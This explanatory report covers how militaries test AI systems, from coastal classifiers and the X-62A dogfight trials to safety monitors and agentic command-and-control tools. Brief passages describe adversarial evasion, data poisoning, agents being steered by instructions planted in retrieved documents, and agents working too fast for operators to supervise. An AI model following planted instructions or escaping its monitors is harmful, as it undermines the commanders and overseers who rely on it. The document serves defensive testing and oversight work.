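# Testing, backup systems and human checks for military AI that is uncertain or in disagreement

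## What military AI systems do and how they fail

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in imagery, rank targets, steer drones and draft plans. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which developers adjust a model's parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples, instead of writing out rules. Such a model may do very well on average and still get a particular case wrong, with nothing in the output to show the error. Militaries therefore test these systems before fielding them, add devices that detect problems during operation, and keep simpler equipment and trained people ready to take over. Most public information about these practices comes from the United States, with some from Britain and NATO.

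Models that learn pose special difficulties, but older kinds of AI, such as expert systems that follow human-written if-then rules, do not. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, classes these older systems as "just software".

### Four kinds of system

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) sorts military AI by function into perception, planning and control, prediction, and decision aids. Sorting systems by their inputs and outputs gives similar groups and makes it clearer what a tester has to check.

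Object recognition software detects objects in images or video and labels them, for example as "person" or "vehicle". The Pentagon brought it to the wars in Iraq and Syria through Project Maven. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State leader, Maven's software detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said the three were farm labourers on their way home; the US military rejected his claim of harm. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but its label did not show whether the people inside were hostile.

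Decision support systems for commanders combine many feeds (positions of friendly units, intelligence records, imagery, supply data) into a map, a ranking or a recommendation. The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it helped to identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons for them in the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) divide the tasks of such systems into situational awareness, planning and prediction, and note that vendors' products tend to cover all three. They are most sceptical of prediction, because events such as popular uprisings lack the dense measurements and known physics that weather forecasters rely on.

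Autonomous vehicles and weapons take in sensor data and put out movement or force. US Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Autonomy means delegating a task to a machine, and AI is one way of carrying out that task. A drone that flies a search pattern by fixed rules can be autonomous without machine learning. The Pentagon therefore has a separate guide for autonomy, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, cites reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine.

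An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, memory and sometimes other agents. The model is usually a large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text to produce likely continuations. A staff officer gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language, with documents and access to databases, and gets back text, such as a summary of enemy movements or several courses of action for a commander to choose between. Companies have shown language-model products that analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to uncrewed vehicles. Probasco and colleagues worry about this breadth because users will push a conversational assistant into tasks that nobody tested it for.

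Language models are already used together with older decision aids. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest in Iran, though it did not directly create targets. Errors in written output can also spread easily. In spring 2026, a false intelligence report prepared with AI circulated across the US military. It described a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

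### Four ways of failing

A hypothetical classifier monitors a stretch of coast. When cameras and radar pick up a contact, meaning any vessel or object worth tracking, the classifier either flags it as hostile or leaves it unflagged. The system can fail in four ways that call for different remedies.

Some inputs are ambiguous. At long range in haze, a fishing boat and a small attack craft may produce the same few pixels, and no model can tell them apart from that image alone. Probasco and colleagues compare this to tossing a fair coin. Enough tosses will establish that heads comes up half the time, but they do not help predict the next toss. More training does little for such inputs. Another look helps, either from closer in or with a different sensor. Otherwise, the model can defer, passing the case to a person or another system instead of answering.

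A military AI system may receive a clear image of something unlike anything in its training data, such as a new type of uncrewed boat seen in good light at close range. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution input. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains the danger with a curve fitted through eleven data points. The curve stays close to the truth where the points are close together. In a wide gap between points, the data do not constrain it, so it may be far from the truth, but it still has a value everywhere in the gap. A trained model is a similar curve in many more dimensions, so it returns an answer for the strange boat just as it does for a familiar tanker, possibly with a high confidence score. A closer look will not help because the image is already clear. The system has to detect that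 the input is unfamiliar and withhold the answer, and the developers have to collect examples for retraining.

Disagreement requires at least two sources, such as a camera model that labels a contact a patrol craft and a radar model that labels it a trawler, each with high confidence. If both labels refer to the same vessel at the same moment, at least one is wrong, but the conflict alone is not enough to tell which. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's rules for operational testing of AI, includes differential testing, in which testers compare the outputs of similar programs and treat any inconsistency as a sign of a fault. During an operation at sea, however, somebody still has to act on the contact, so the system needs a rule for settling the conflict.

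Components can also agree because they share an error. Suppose a ship register still lists a hull as naval two years after its sale to a fishing company, and the classifier, the radar display and the watch officer's reference file all draw on that register. All three agree that the ship is naval, so no alarm sounds. Engineers call it common-mode failure when one cause makes supposedly separate components fail together. Another model reading the same register would repeat the mistake, which only information from a source that does not rely on the register can expose.

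A strike in Iran followed much of this pattern, though accounts differ on how far software was to blame. On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the rest. US intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying American press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry. It also reports that some staff at Central Command, which ran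 the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated records. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. That seems fair as far as the outdated record goes, but the article also explains that a human review might have changed nothing, because reviewers had little reason to doubt the target without comparing new satellite photographs with old ones. According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike*, the targeting platform did issue alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but staff ignored them for the sake of speed. An alert that a record is old is weaker than an alert that it is wrong, but it was still a reason to check again.

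### Why war makes these failures more likely

Civilian models that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Conditions also change in war, where an opponent is trying to make the models fail.

Deception exploits several of these weaknesses at once. A crew may disguise an attack craft as a fishing boat to make it hard to identify. Some camouflage patterns defeat image-recognition models but would not confuse any human observer. The Department of Defense guidebook calls these "adversarial instances". An enemy who corrupts training data, a technique known as data poisoning, can introduce the same error into every model trained on it.

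The events that matter most are also rare. Adversaries hide their most valuable equipment, and they may not have much of it, so developers have few examples for training and testers have few for testing. Much of what a model encounters in the first week of a war may be unlike anything in its training data. Browne and Bailey give a more ordinary example, a vision model trained mostly on desert terrain and then deployed in jungle.

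Equipment changes during a conflict. The Department of Defense manual requires test plans to list the measures that testers must re-evaluate as new sensors and data feeds arrive and as the threat changes. A model may also behave differently once engineers have compressed it to fit the hardware on another platform. If engineers upgrade one sensor but not another, the two may no longer agree as they did before.

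Units with poor communications may fail to report their position or status accurately, leaving old entries in the common picture that conflict with live ones. But a platform with a good link can flood the data stream with one sensor's view of one area, and Probasco and colleagues warn that people and computers will then rely too heavily on that source. If jamming cuts a drone's link, the drone also cannot pass a doubtful case to anyone.

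### The vocabulary of testing

Test and evaluation (T&E) means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the real task. If a coast is foggy for half the year, a coastal classifier built to a clear-weather specification can pass verification but should fail validation. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for the data they use to tune a model during development, and the word appears in both senses in Pentagon documents.

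Developmental testing happens while engineers are building the system. It measures performance and risk to inform the engineers and the officials managing the purchase. Operational testing examines the complete system, including its human users, under conditions that represent real missions. It mainly assesses whether the system is effective, suitable for the people who must run it, and able to survive attack. For AI, the Department of Defense manual calls for an independent test dataset that the developers never see and that includes out-of-distribution examples. The manual does not yet cover generative AI, which includes language models.

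A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions (targets, weather, sensors, enemy behaviour) for which it is specified and tested. Engineers can describe much of an aircraft's envelope as ranges of altitude, speed and weather. The aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly within those ranges, and engineers can use physics to predict where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. They have no comparable theory for machine learning. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, points of unacceptable performance may be scattered through the envelope instead of lying along its edge, so good results under two similar conditions do not guarantee a good result in between.

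### What a flag is worth

Suppose the coastal classifier sees 10,000 contacts a month, of which 100 are hostile. It finds 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Both figures sound good. Testers would set out the month in a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

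Only 95 of the classifier's 194 flags (49%) are correct, so an officer who treats a flag as near-proof of hostility will be wrong about half the time.

Recall is the share of hostile contacts that the classifier finds, here 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 49%. The gap between them comes from the base rate, the proportion of contacts that are hostile at all. Write *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless contacts wrongly flagged, and

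precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *r* and *f* stay the same, precision rises to 91% when 1,000 of the 10,000 contacts are hostile and falls to about 9% when only 10 are. On a test set that is half hostile, which a developer might well assemble to get enough hostile examples, precision is 99%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. To reach 90% precision on the original coast with the same recall, the developers would have to cut false flags from 99 a month to about 10.

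Overall accuracy is misleading here. The classifier labels 9,896 of 10,000 contacts correctly, but a broken one that never flagged anything would label 9,900 correctly.

Whether an error rate is per image or per object also matters. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that errs on 5% of images. If inspecting an item takes 30 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. The coastal classifier's 1% is a rate per vessel. If it were a rate per image, with 30 images of each vessel, about 26% of harmless vessels would be falsely flagged at least once, under the same assumption.

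### The order of the defences

Before anyone relies on the system, testing should establish the rates in the table and the conditions under which they hold. In use, the system needs a way to detect its own uncertainty. This depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When sources conflict, an arbitration rule determines which one to act on, if either. If the trouble is serious enough, an automatic fallback switches control to a simpler system or a safe state. If no automatic system can be trusted, the crew works manually. The final defence is the human check, made by a person who has the information, authority and time to stop or correct the system, and some resistance to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

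Uncertainty detection, arbitration and automatic fallback all depend on some sign of trouble. An error that every component shares may produce no such sign, in which case only testing beforehand or a person with information from another source can catch it. On the notional coast, that person receives six or seven flags a day, about half of them false. None of the five hostile vessels that the classifier missed was flagged, so they will go unnoticed unless someone also examines unflagged contacts.

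## Testing before a system is fielded

A machine-learning model can do well in two conditions and still fail in one that lies between them. For this reason, the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, issued in February 2025, starts from the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, quotes a national commission on AI as saying that "an entirely new type of T&E will be needed". Most of the steps are familiar from testing other equipment, but testers can trust each result less and have to search harder for bad cases.

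### Writing down the envelope

For the notional coastal classifier, the first document would state which vessels it must recognise, at what ranges, in what weather and light, with which cameras and radars, and against what attempts at concealment. It would also set pass marks based on how seriously each kind of error would affect a commander. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical-agent detector. If the contract rewards the developer only for detecting attacks, training will penalise missed attacks so heavily that false alarms multiply, and troops may end up with a detector they cannot use. Similarly, a coastal contract that rewarded only recall would produce a classifier that wrongly flags many fishing boats. Testers therefore need to know what quantity the developers are maximising and warn the programme manager if it does not fit the mission.

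Testers then check that the data covers the envelope, that the labels are right and that nobody has tampered with the files. Developers commonly hold back 10 to 30% of their data for testing, but those examples come from the same collection as the rest and share its gaps. The Department of Defense manual for operational testing (DoDM 5000.101, December 2024) therefore separates four datasets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers, so that both sides measure the same thing. The fourth is the independent set, which developers never see and which shares no examples with the others.

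The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data. Testers learn little about how the model handles new conditions if the two are too similar, even when it scores well, and they learn little from its failure if the two are too different. The Department of Defense guidebook treats measures of similarity as a research topic and relies, at first, on experts to judge whether the data match the place where the system will work.

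### Choosing test points

Suppose the envelope has four factors with three levels each. That makes 81 combinations. Testers who can afford only nine sets of trials can still include every pair of levels at least once:

| Set | Visibility | Range | Sea | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Short | Calm | Day |
| 2 | Clear | Medium | Moderate | Dusk |
| 3 | Clear | Long | Rough | Night |
| 4 | Haze | Short | Moderate | Night |
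| 5 | Haze | Medium | Rough | Day |
| 6 | Haze | Long | Calm | Dusk |
| 7 | Fog | Short | Rough | Dusk |
| 8 | Fog | Medium | Calm | Night |
| 9 | Fog | Long | Moderate | Day |

This is a small example of combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the Department of Defense manual. The table includes fog at night (set 8), fog at long range (set 9) and long range at night (set 3), but no set combines all three. The nine sets cover only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations, so they will probably miss a fault that occurs only when three particular conditions are present at once.

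Testers would fit a smooth curve through the results for ordinary equipment, but the Department of Defense guidebook warns that doing this for machine learning makes it look more predictable than it is. The guidebook calls for measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Well-spaced test points are enough to estimate the average. To search for the worst case, testers run a test, see where the model did badly, and choose the next input close by, usually with automated tools in a simulator. On the coast, a search might begin with a correctly labelled trawler and vary its heading and the angle of the sun until the label changes. Testers should also add points at the limits of the envelope and in regions with few training examples.

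A system's average performance can be much better than its worst-case performance. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by four Air Force officers (Browne, Harp and colleagues), cites KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. KataGo lost more than 97% of its games against strategies designed to exploit its weaknesses.

When nobody knows the right answer for a test input, testers can change the input in a way that should not matter and check that the output stays the same. This is called metamorphic testing. For instance, a model that identifies a ship as a trawler should still do so when the image is mirrored. For some models, testers can also prove mathematically a limit on the worst error.

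### From the simulator to the crew

The Department of Defense guidebook expects developers to integrate a model in stages. They connect it first to a purely digital simulation of the whole system, then to a mixture of simulation and real hardware, then to a prototype, and finally to equipment close to the production version. Each stage is more realistic than the last and takes more time and manual work. If testers trace a fault to the model, developers may have to return to collecting data, so a schedule that allows only one pass through the stages is probably too short.

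Simulation allows testers to try rare and dangerous events cheaply. Its weakness is that an AI model may depend on details that a human would ignore, such as sensor noise or a slight delay between the camera and the processor. The guidebook therefore includes questions about whether the simulator reproduces realistic sensor inputs, timing and randomness, and whether anyone has statistically compared its predictions with the real system's behavior. A simulator that the military has already approved for conventional equipment will probably need new approval for AI. CNAS (2024) recommends that test plans specify when and how much testers will use simulation and how they will validate it.

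Hardware causes problems that a simulator may omit. The classifier may run too slowly on a patrol boat's processor, or the boat may not keep the processor cool enough. A dirty lens alone may spoil the classifier's performance.

Live trials test the operators as well as the system. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers assess how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The choice of crew affects the result, because an engineer who knows how the classifier tends to fail can catch errors that a tired watch officer would miss. The department's guidebook calls for representative troops instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

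### Degraded, deceptive and unfamiliar inputs

The Department of Defense manual describes negative testing, in which testers deliberately supply invalid or unexpected inputs, and fuzz testing, in which software generates them at random. Tests of how well a system survives attack must cover data poisoning, evasion (fooling the model with a crafted input) and attempts to learn about the model by querying it.

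For the classifier, testers could smear salt on the lens, drop video frames and jam the radar. They could also hang fishing nets over an attack craft, or show the model a type of uncrewed boat absent from its training data. These tests need different scoring. With a salted lens, the classifier should keep working down to some stated level. With the unfamiliar boat, it should defer, so counting every withheld answer as an error would penalise the behaviour testers want.

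According to Browne and colleagues, Marines defeated a surveillance system built for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, by walking around in a cardboard box, holding up branches and turning somersaults. In another case, researchers fooled radar-image classifiers without knowing how they worked. They made changes that no person would notice, and the classifiers mislabelled tanks and other military vehicles up to 64% of the time. Engineers might well have included this second kind of attack in a test plan, but they are less likely to think of the Marines' tricks, which is a good reason to let ordinary troops attack the system in any way they like.

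### How many error-free trials are enough

Suppose that a system has a fixed probability *p* of failing in any one trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers reject any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

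*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. That limit is about 3% after 100 trials and 1% after 300. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. A good system can also fail such a test through bad luck. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, three times better than the requirement, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

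The limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 30,000 trials without a failure are spread evenly over the 81 combinations above, each combination gets about 370, which is only enough to show that its failure rate is below 0.8%.

Now suppose that only 300 of the 30,000 trials took place in fog. From those 300, testers can conclude only that the failure rate in fog is below about 1%. If the navy moves the classifier to a coast with fog half the time, the overall failure rate there could be about 0.5%, which is fifty times the tested figure. Testers who recorded the weather for each trial can redo the calculation for the new coast, but they cannot set an upper limit on the failure rate for a condition that never occurred in the trials, such as the unfamiliar uncrewed boat.

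Field conditions can also differ in ways that nobody thought to record. Browne and colleagues cite software for detecting breast cancer whose performance fell from 93% to 70% when researchers moved it to another hospital with different lighting, patients and photographic procedures. In war, the opponent chooses many of the conditions. An enemy crew that finds a working disguise will use it every time, so what matters then is the system's failure rate against that disguise.

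Test trials can easily fail to be independent of one another. Thirty thousand video frames of one trawler are closer to one trial than to 30,000, and runs in a simulator all share that simulator's errors.

### The dogfighting trials

DARPA's work on air combat is the best-known American attempt to take machine learning from a simulator into a fighter aircraft. Eight organisations entered AI pilots in its AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, and the winner, built by Heron Systems, beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulation, as The Cipher Brief reported. But the software had an advantage, because, as Browne and colleagues point out, it had perfect information about its opponent's position, speed and direction, and the pilot did not.

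A follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified for research. The AI learned to fight in billions of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. It used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The Department of Defense manual leaves out reinforcement learning, so its procedures would not cover this kind of AI. The AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rule against breaking the aircraft. Engineers added the structural limits before the live flights.

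Those flights began in late 2022, with safety pilots on board who could disengage the AI. DARPA saved a year or more by skipping a planned intermediate phase with smaller aircraft, according to a statement carried by SpaceWar. The team used data from each flight to improve the simulator. The chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told Fortune (2024) that "it's all guesswork" until you fly.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that it flew defensively at first and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The Air Force classified the outcomes. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, flew in the aircraft in 2024 and described "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot.

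Browne and colleagues, some of whom are test pilots, think outsiders have read too much into these trials. The AI was active only during parts of each flight. It could not take off, set up the fight or land, and the opposing aircraft had to send it continuous, high-quality data. The Air Force had said in a press release that nobody touched the controls throughout Kendall's flight, but corrected this after the four officers asked. The trials are good evidence that software can manoeuvre a real fighter at close quarters when it knows where the opponent is, but very little evidence that it can find an opponent.

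Accounts also differ on how smoothly the AI moved from simulator to aircraft. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report *Safe and Effective*, said at its launch that the AI stopped performing as it had in simulation once it was in a real aircraft. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as saying that many of the novel behaviours that had excited the developers gave the test pilots reason to switch the autonomy off and end the test. But the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, told the magazine that the pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights before the dogfights. Kohler reports that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights either.

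Perhaps Wallin was describing pilots who ended a test early out of caution, while Hefron was counting only cases where they had no choice. Neither said so, however, and their accounts still conflict. Wallin's general point does not depend on resolving that conflict. Training that rewards software only for winning does not encourage it to fly in a way its crew can tolerate. The CNAS report recommends placing operators with developers early so that such problems are found while they are still easy to fix.

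Even the official version supports only a modest claim about reliability. If each of the 21 test flights before the dogfights counts as an independent trial with no takeover, the 95% upper limit on the takeover rate is about 13% per flight, or roughly one takeover in every seven or eight flights. This calculation is generous because the flights did not all test the same system. Kohler reports more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

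Later trials on the same aircraft followed a similar order. Before Lockheed Martin's AI flew missile-evasion tests, engineers calibrated a simulator to the X-62A and checked the AI's behaviour with hardware in the loop, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. The live tests covered more than a hundred test points.

### Testing the backup and the handover

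The X-62A could carry unproven software because an older system protected the aircraft. According to The Air Current, this system's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s, and the programme did not change it.

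A new system has no track record, so its monitor, switch and backup need their own tests. The Department of Defense guidebook asks testers to verify that the monitor can tell in real time when the AI is dependable, and that the system switches promptly to the backup and back. The backup must perform adequately in the cases where it takes over. If the backup is a person, testers must also consider attention, fatigue and response time.

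Natural failures may be too rare to test the monitor and backup, so testers cause faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. On a patrol drone, they might freeze the camera image while the aircraft keeps moving, add a constant error to the altimeter, delay the data by half a second, or replace the AI's commands with a hard turn towards the ground. They would start in simulation, then move to the bench, and then to flight at a height that leaves ample room to recover. For each fault, they record whether the monitor detected it, how long detection and switching took, and what the aircraft was doing when the backup took over. They also need runs without faults to count false alarms, because crews will soon look for a way to disable a monitor that trips every few minutes.

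Tests should start the backup from bad positions. An autopilot that works well in level flight may not recover from a steep bank at low speed, where a failing AI could leave the aircraft. Gray told The Air Current that after a safety trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially". A test pilot expects those first seconds, but other operators may not, so they should experience them in trials, without warning and late in a shift, before facing them in service.

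Testers should also attack the protective equipment. If the monitor crashes, the drone may switch to the backup or leave the AI in control unmonitored, and the designers should know which will happen.

Fault injection can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. The chance of an uncaught failure is the chance that the AI fails multiplied by the chance that the backup misses that failure. To show that the product is below 1 in 10,000, testers could show that the AI fails less than once in 1,000 trials and that the backup misses fewer than one failure in ten. The first takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the second takes 29 injected faults, all caught. The total is about a tenth of the 30,000 trials needed to test the whole system directly, but confidence in the combined result drops to about 90%, since either limit could be wrong.

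The larger drawback is the assumption that the injected faults resemble the AI's real failures. If a disguise fools both the AI and the monitor, the backup may miss nearly every such failure, and there is no real saving.

### The cost of delay

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, lists testing requirements among eight bottlenecks to rapid AI adoption by the US military. The services used to upgrade software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of tests. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI updates to arrive in "hours and days, not months and years", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Without them, he said, a model becomes outdated in a war and may become worse than no AI. Nobody can run 30,000 live trials on every update,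 and delays harm troops who are waiting for a useful system.

Shanahan was equally worried about haste. He warned that a force that fields systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China will discover on the battlefield that some of them do not work. For wartime, he suggested putting qualified AI testers in the units. The Department of Defense guidebook describes another partial remedy, fielding a system in phases that begin with limited functions or a few selected users.

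Wallin proposes scaling the testing effort to the risk. He told the same audience that an AI system for personnel administration needs very different tests from a weapon, and that treating all systems alike can slow testing down. The Department of Defense manual already ties the scope of operational testing to an assessment of mission risk. Tools that can tolerate more errors need fewer trials. If a tool for drafting leave rosters can tolerate one error in a hundred, 300 trials without an error are enough, which might take a few days. The CNAS report adds that test-safety rules written for crewed aircraft are a poor fit for uncrewed ones, because losing an uncrewed aircraft may cost a lot of money but does not kill a pilot.

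Scaling testing to risk is the better policy, but it depends on judging the risk correctly, and the type of product is a poor guide. The outdated record behind the Minab school strike was in a database, which few people would have considered as risky as a missile. Assessors have to trace each output to the final decision it informs.

Safety measures can save a test programme time. Because the safety trips contained whatever the AI did, Gray's team could class every test flight as low risk. Engineers could change the software and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The X-62A benefited from a monitor that was already more than twenty years old and a pilot on board who could take over. Developers of a new drone would have to build and test such protection before it saved them any time.

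## Testing language models and AI agents used by military staffs

Pentagon staff officers have been able to choose between ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative AI, since 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

In June 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced Agent Network, a programme of AI agents that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds (*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*). The main contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department stresses that the agents do not select or strike targets on their own. It also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but the announcement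 does not describe the tests. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network.

Other offices are letting people build their own agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official outside the programme described the mood as enthusiastic but called keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge.

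The methods in the Pentagon's operational testing manual suit a classifier that labels images, but an agent selects what to read, stores information from it, and takes many steps before anyone sees a result.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice, they asked what it assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups, and argue that agents weaken all eight.

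| Group | What ordinary tests assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the relevant behaviour in advance and divide it into classes | Devise new sequences of actions to reach a goal |
| | Testers know what the inputs will be | Choose its own sources |
| | The connected tools and systems stay the same | Gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Build each step on the last, so that small differences grow |
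| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Change its behaviour as its memory fills |
| | The objective stays fixed | Reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Parts behave together much as they did in separate tests | Pass free text to other agents, which interpret it |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | Work too fast, or too obscurely, for the operator to follow |

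When a system can behave in many ways, testers usually sort its behaviour into classes and check a sample from each. Suppose an agent makes two proposals, one to move a unit that repairs vehicles and another to move a unit that is screening the main attack, which begins in an hour. Richard and colleagues point out that a tester who sorts outputs by type would put both proposals in the class "reassign a unit" and might check only the harmless one, moving the repair unit.

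Test results are also harder to interpret when an agent picks its own sources. On the notional coast, testers can add fog and see how the classifier's error rate changes. An agent might respond to the fog by consulting a different radar feed or an old patrol report. If its performance then drops, testers cannot easily tell whether the fog or the new source was responsible. Retrieved text can also contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user, so an enemy who plants a document where the agent will retrieve it may be able to steer the agent.

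Models that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from each of two models alone, but 43% of the time by using them together. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and no military system, but it is a good reason to test a team of agents as a whole.

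Memory can also invalidate the 3/*n* rule for error-free trials, which assumes a fixed failure rate and independent trials. An agent that carries memories from one trial to the next may violate both assumptions. Testers can make both assumptions hold by wiping the memory before each trial, but they would then be testing the agent without the memory it will have in use.

### Two staffs, and one long memory

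Richard and colleagues illustrate repeatability with a planning agent that works through a campaign over many sessions. Two staffs give it the same problem and information. Perhaps the agent starts with a port in one run and an airfield in the other, and everything afterwards builds on that start. The staffs receive different plans, possibly at different times, although neither staff has made a mistake. Officers can judge each plan on its merits, but this does not show them how widely the agent's plans vary. Two headquarters that are supposed to coordinate may be working from incompatible options.

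Another of their scenarios concerns an agent that maintains a picture of the sea for a group of warships. When the watch changes, the new officer receives an up-to-date picture, but the agent doesn't mark which parts are sightings and which are its own inferences from earlier sightings. If it guessed on Monday that a trawler was scouting for the enemy, that guess could look like a fact by Thursday and affect how the agent interprets the trawler's movements. Current practice doesn't trigger a retest because nobody has changed the software. The records therefore describe an unchanged system, even though the test evidence for it is out of date. Freezing the agent's memory would solve this, but it would also remove the continuity between watches that the agent was meant to provide.

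Memory seems the harder of the two problems. Before fielding an agent, testers can find variation between its plans by running it again, but they will miss drift that takes weeks of real use to develop.

Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from published methods and the properties of agents, without testing any system. They acknowledge that classified programmes may have dealt with some of the weaknesses. Other experiments support parts of the argument. In work that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers changed only an agent's memory and traced changes in its behaviour to the memory, though not in a military setting.

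### What testers can still claim

On this analysis, no published method supports a claim as broad as "this agent is reliable for planning". Richard and colleagues think that narrower claims could hold up as methods mature:

- The agent is suitable for a stated role in a stated setting, such as summarising ship reports for one task group.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid course of action even when the final answer looks acceptable.
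- Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they go ahead.
- Variation between runs stays within a declared limit.

Under the proposal, some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring the system after it is fielded. Where evidence is missing, a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and approval would expire under a stated condition. Claims about the system would then go into an assurance case, the documented argument for relying on it.

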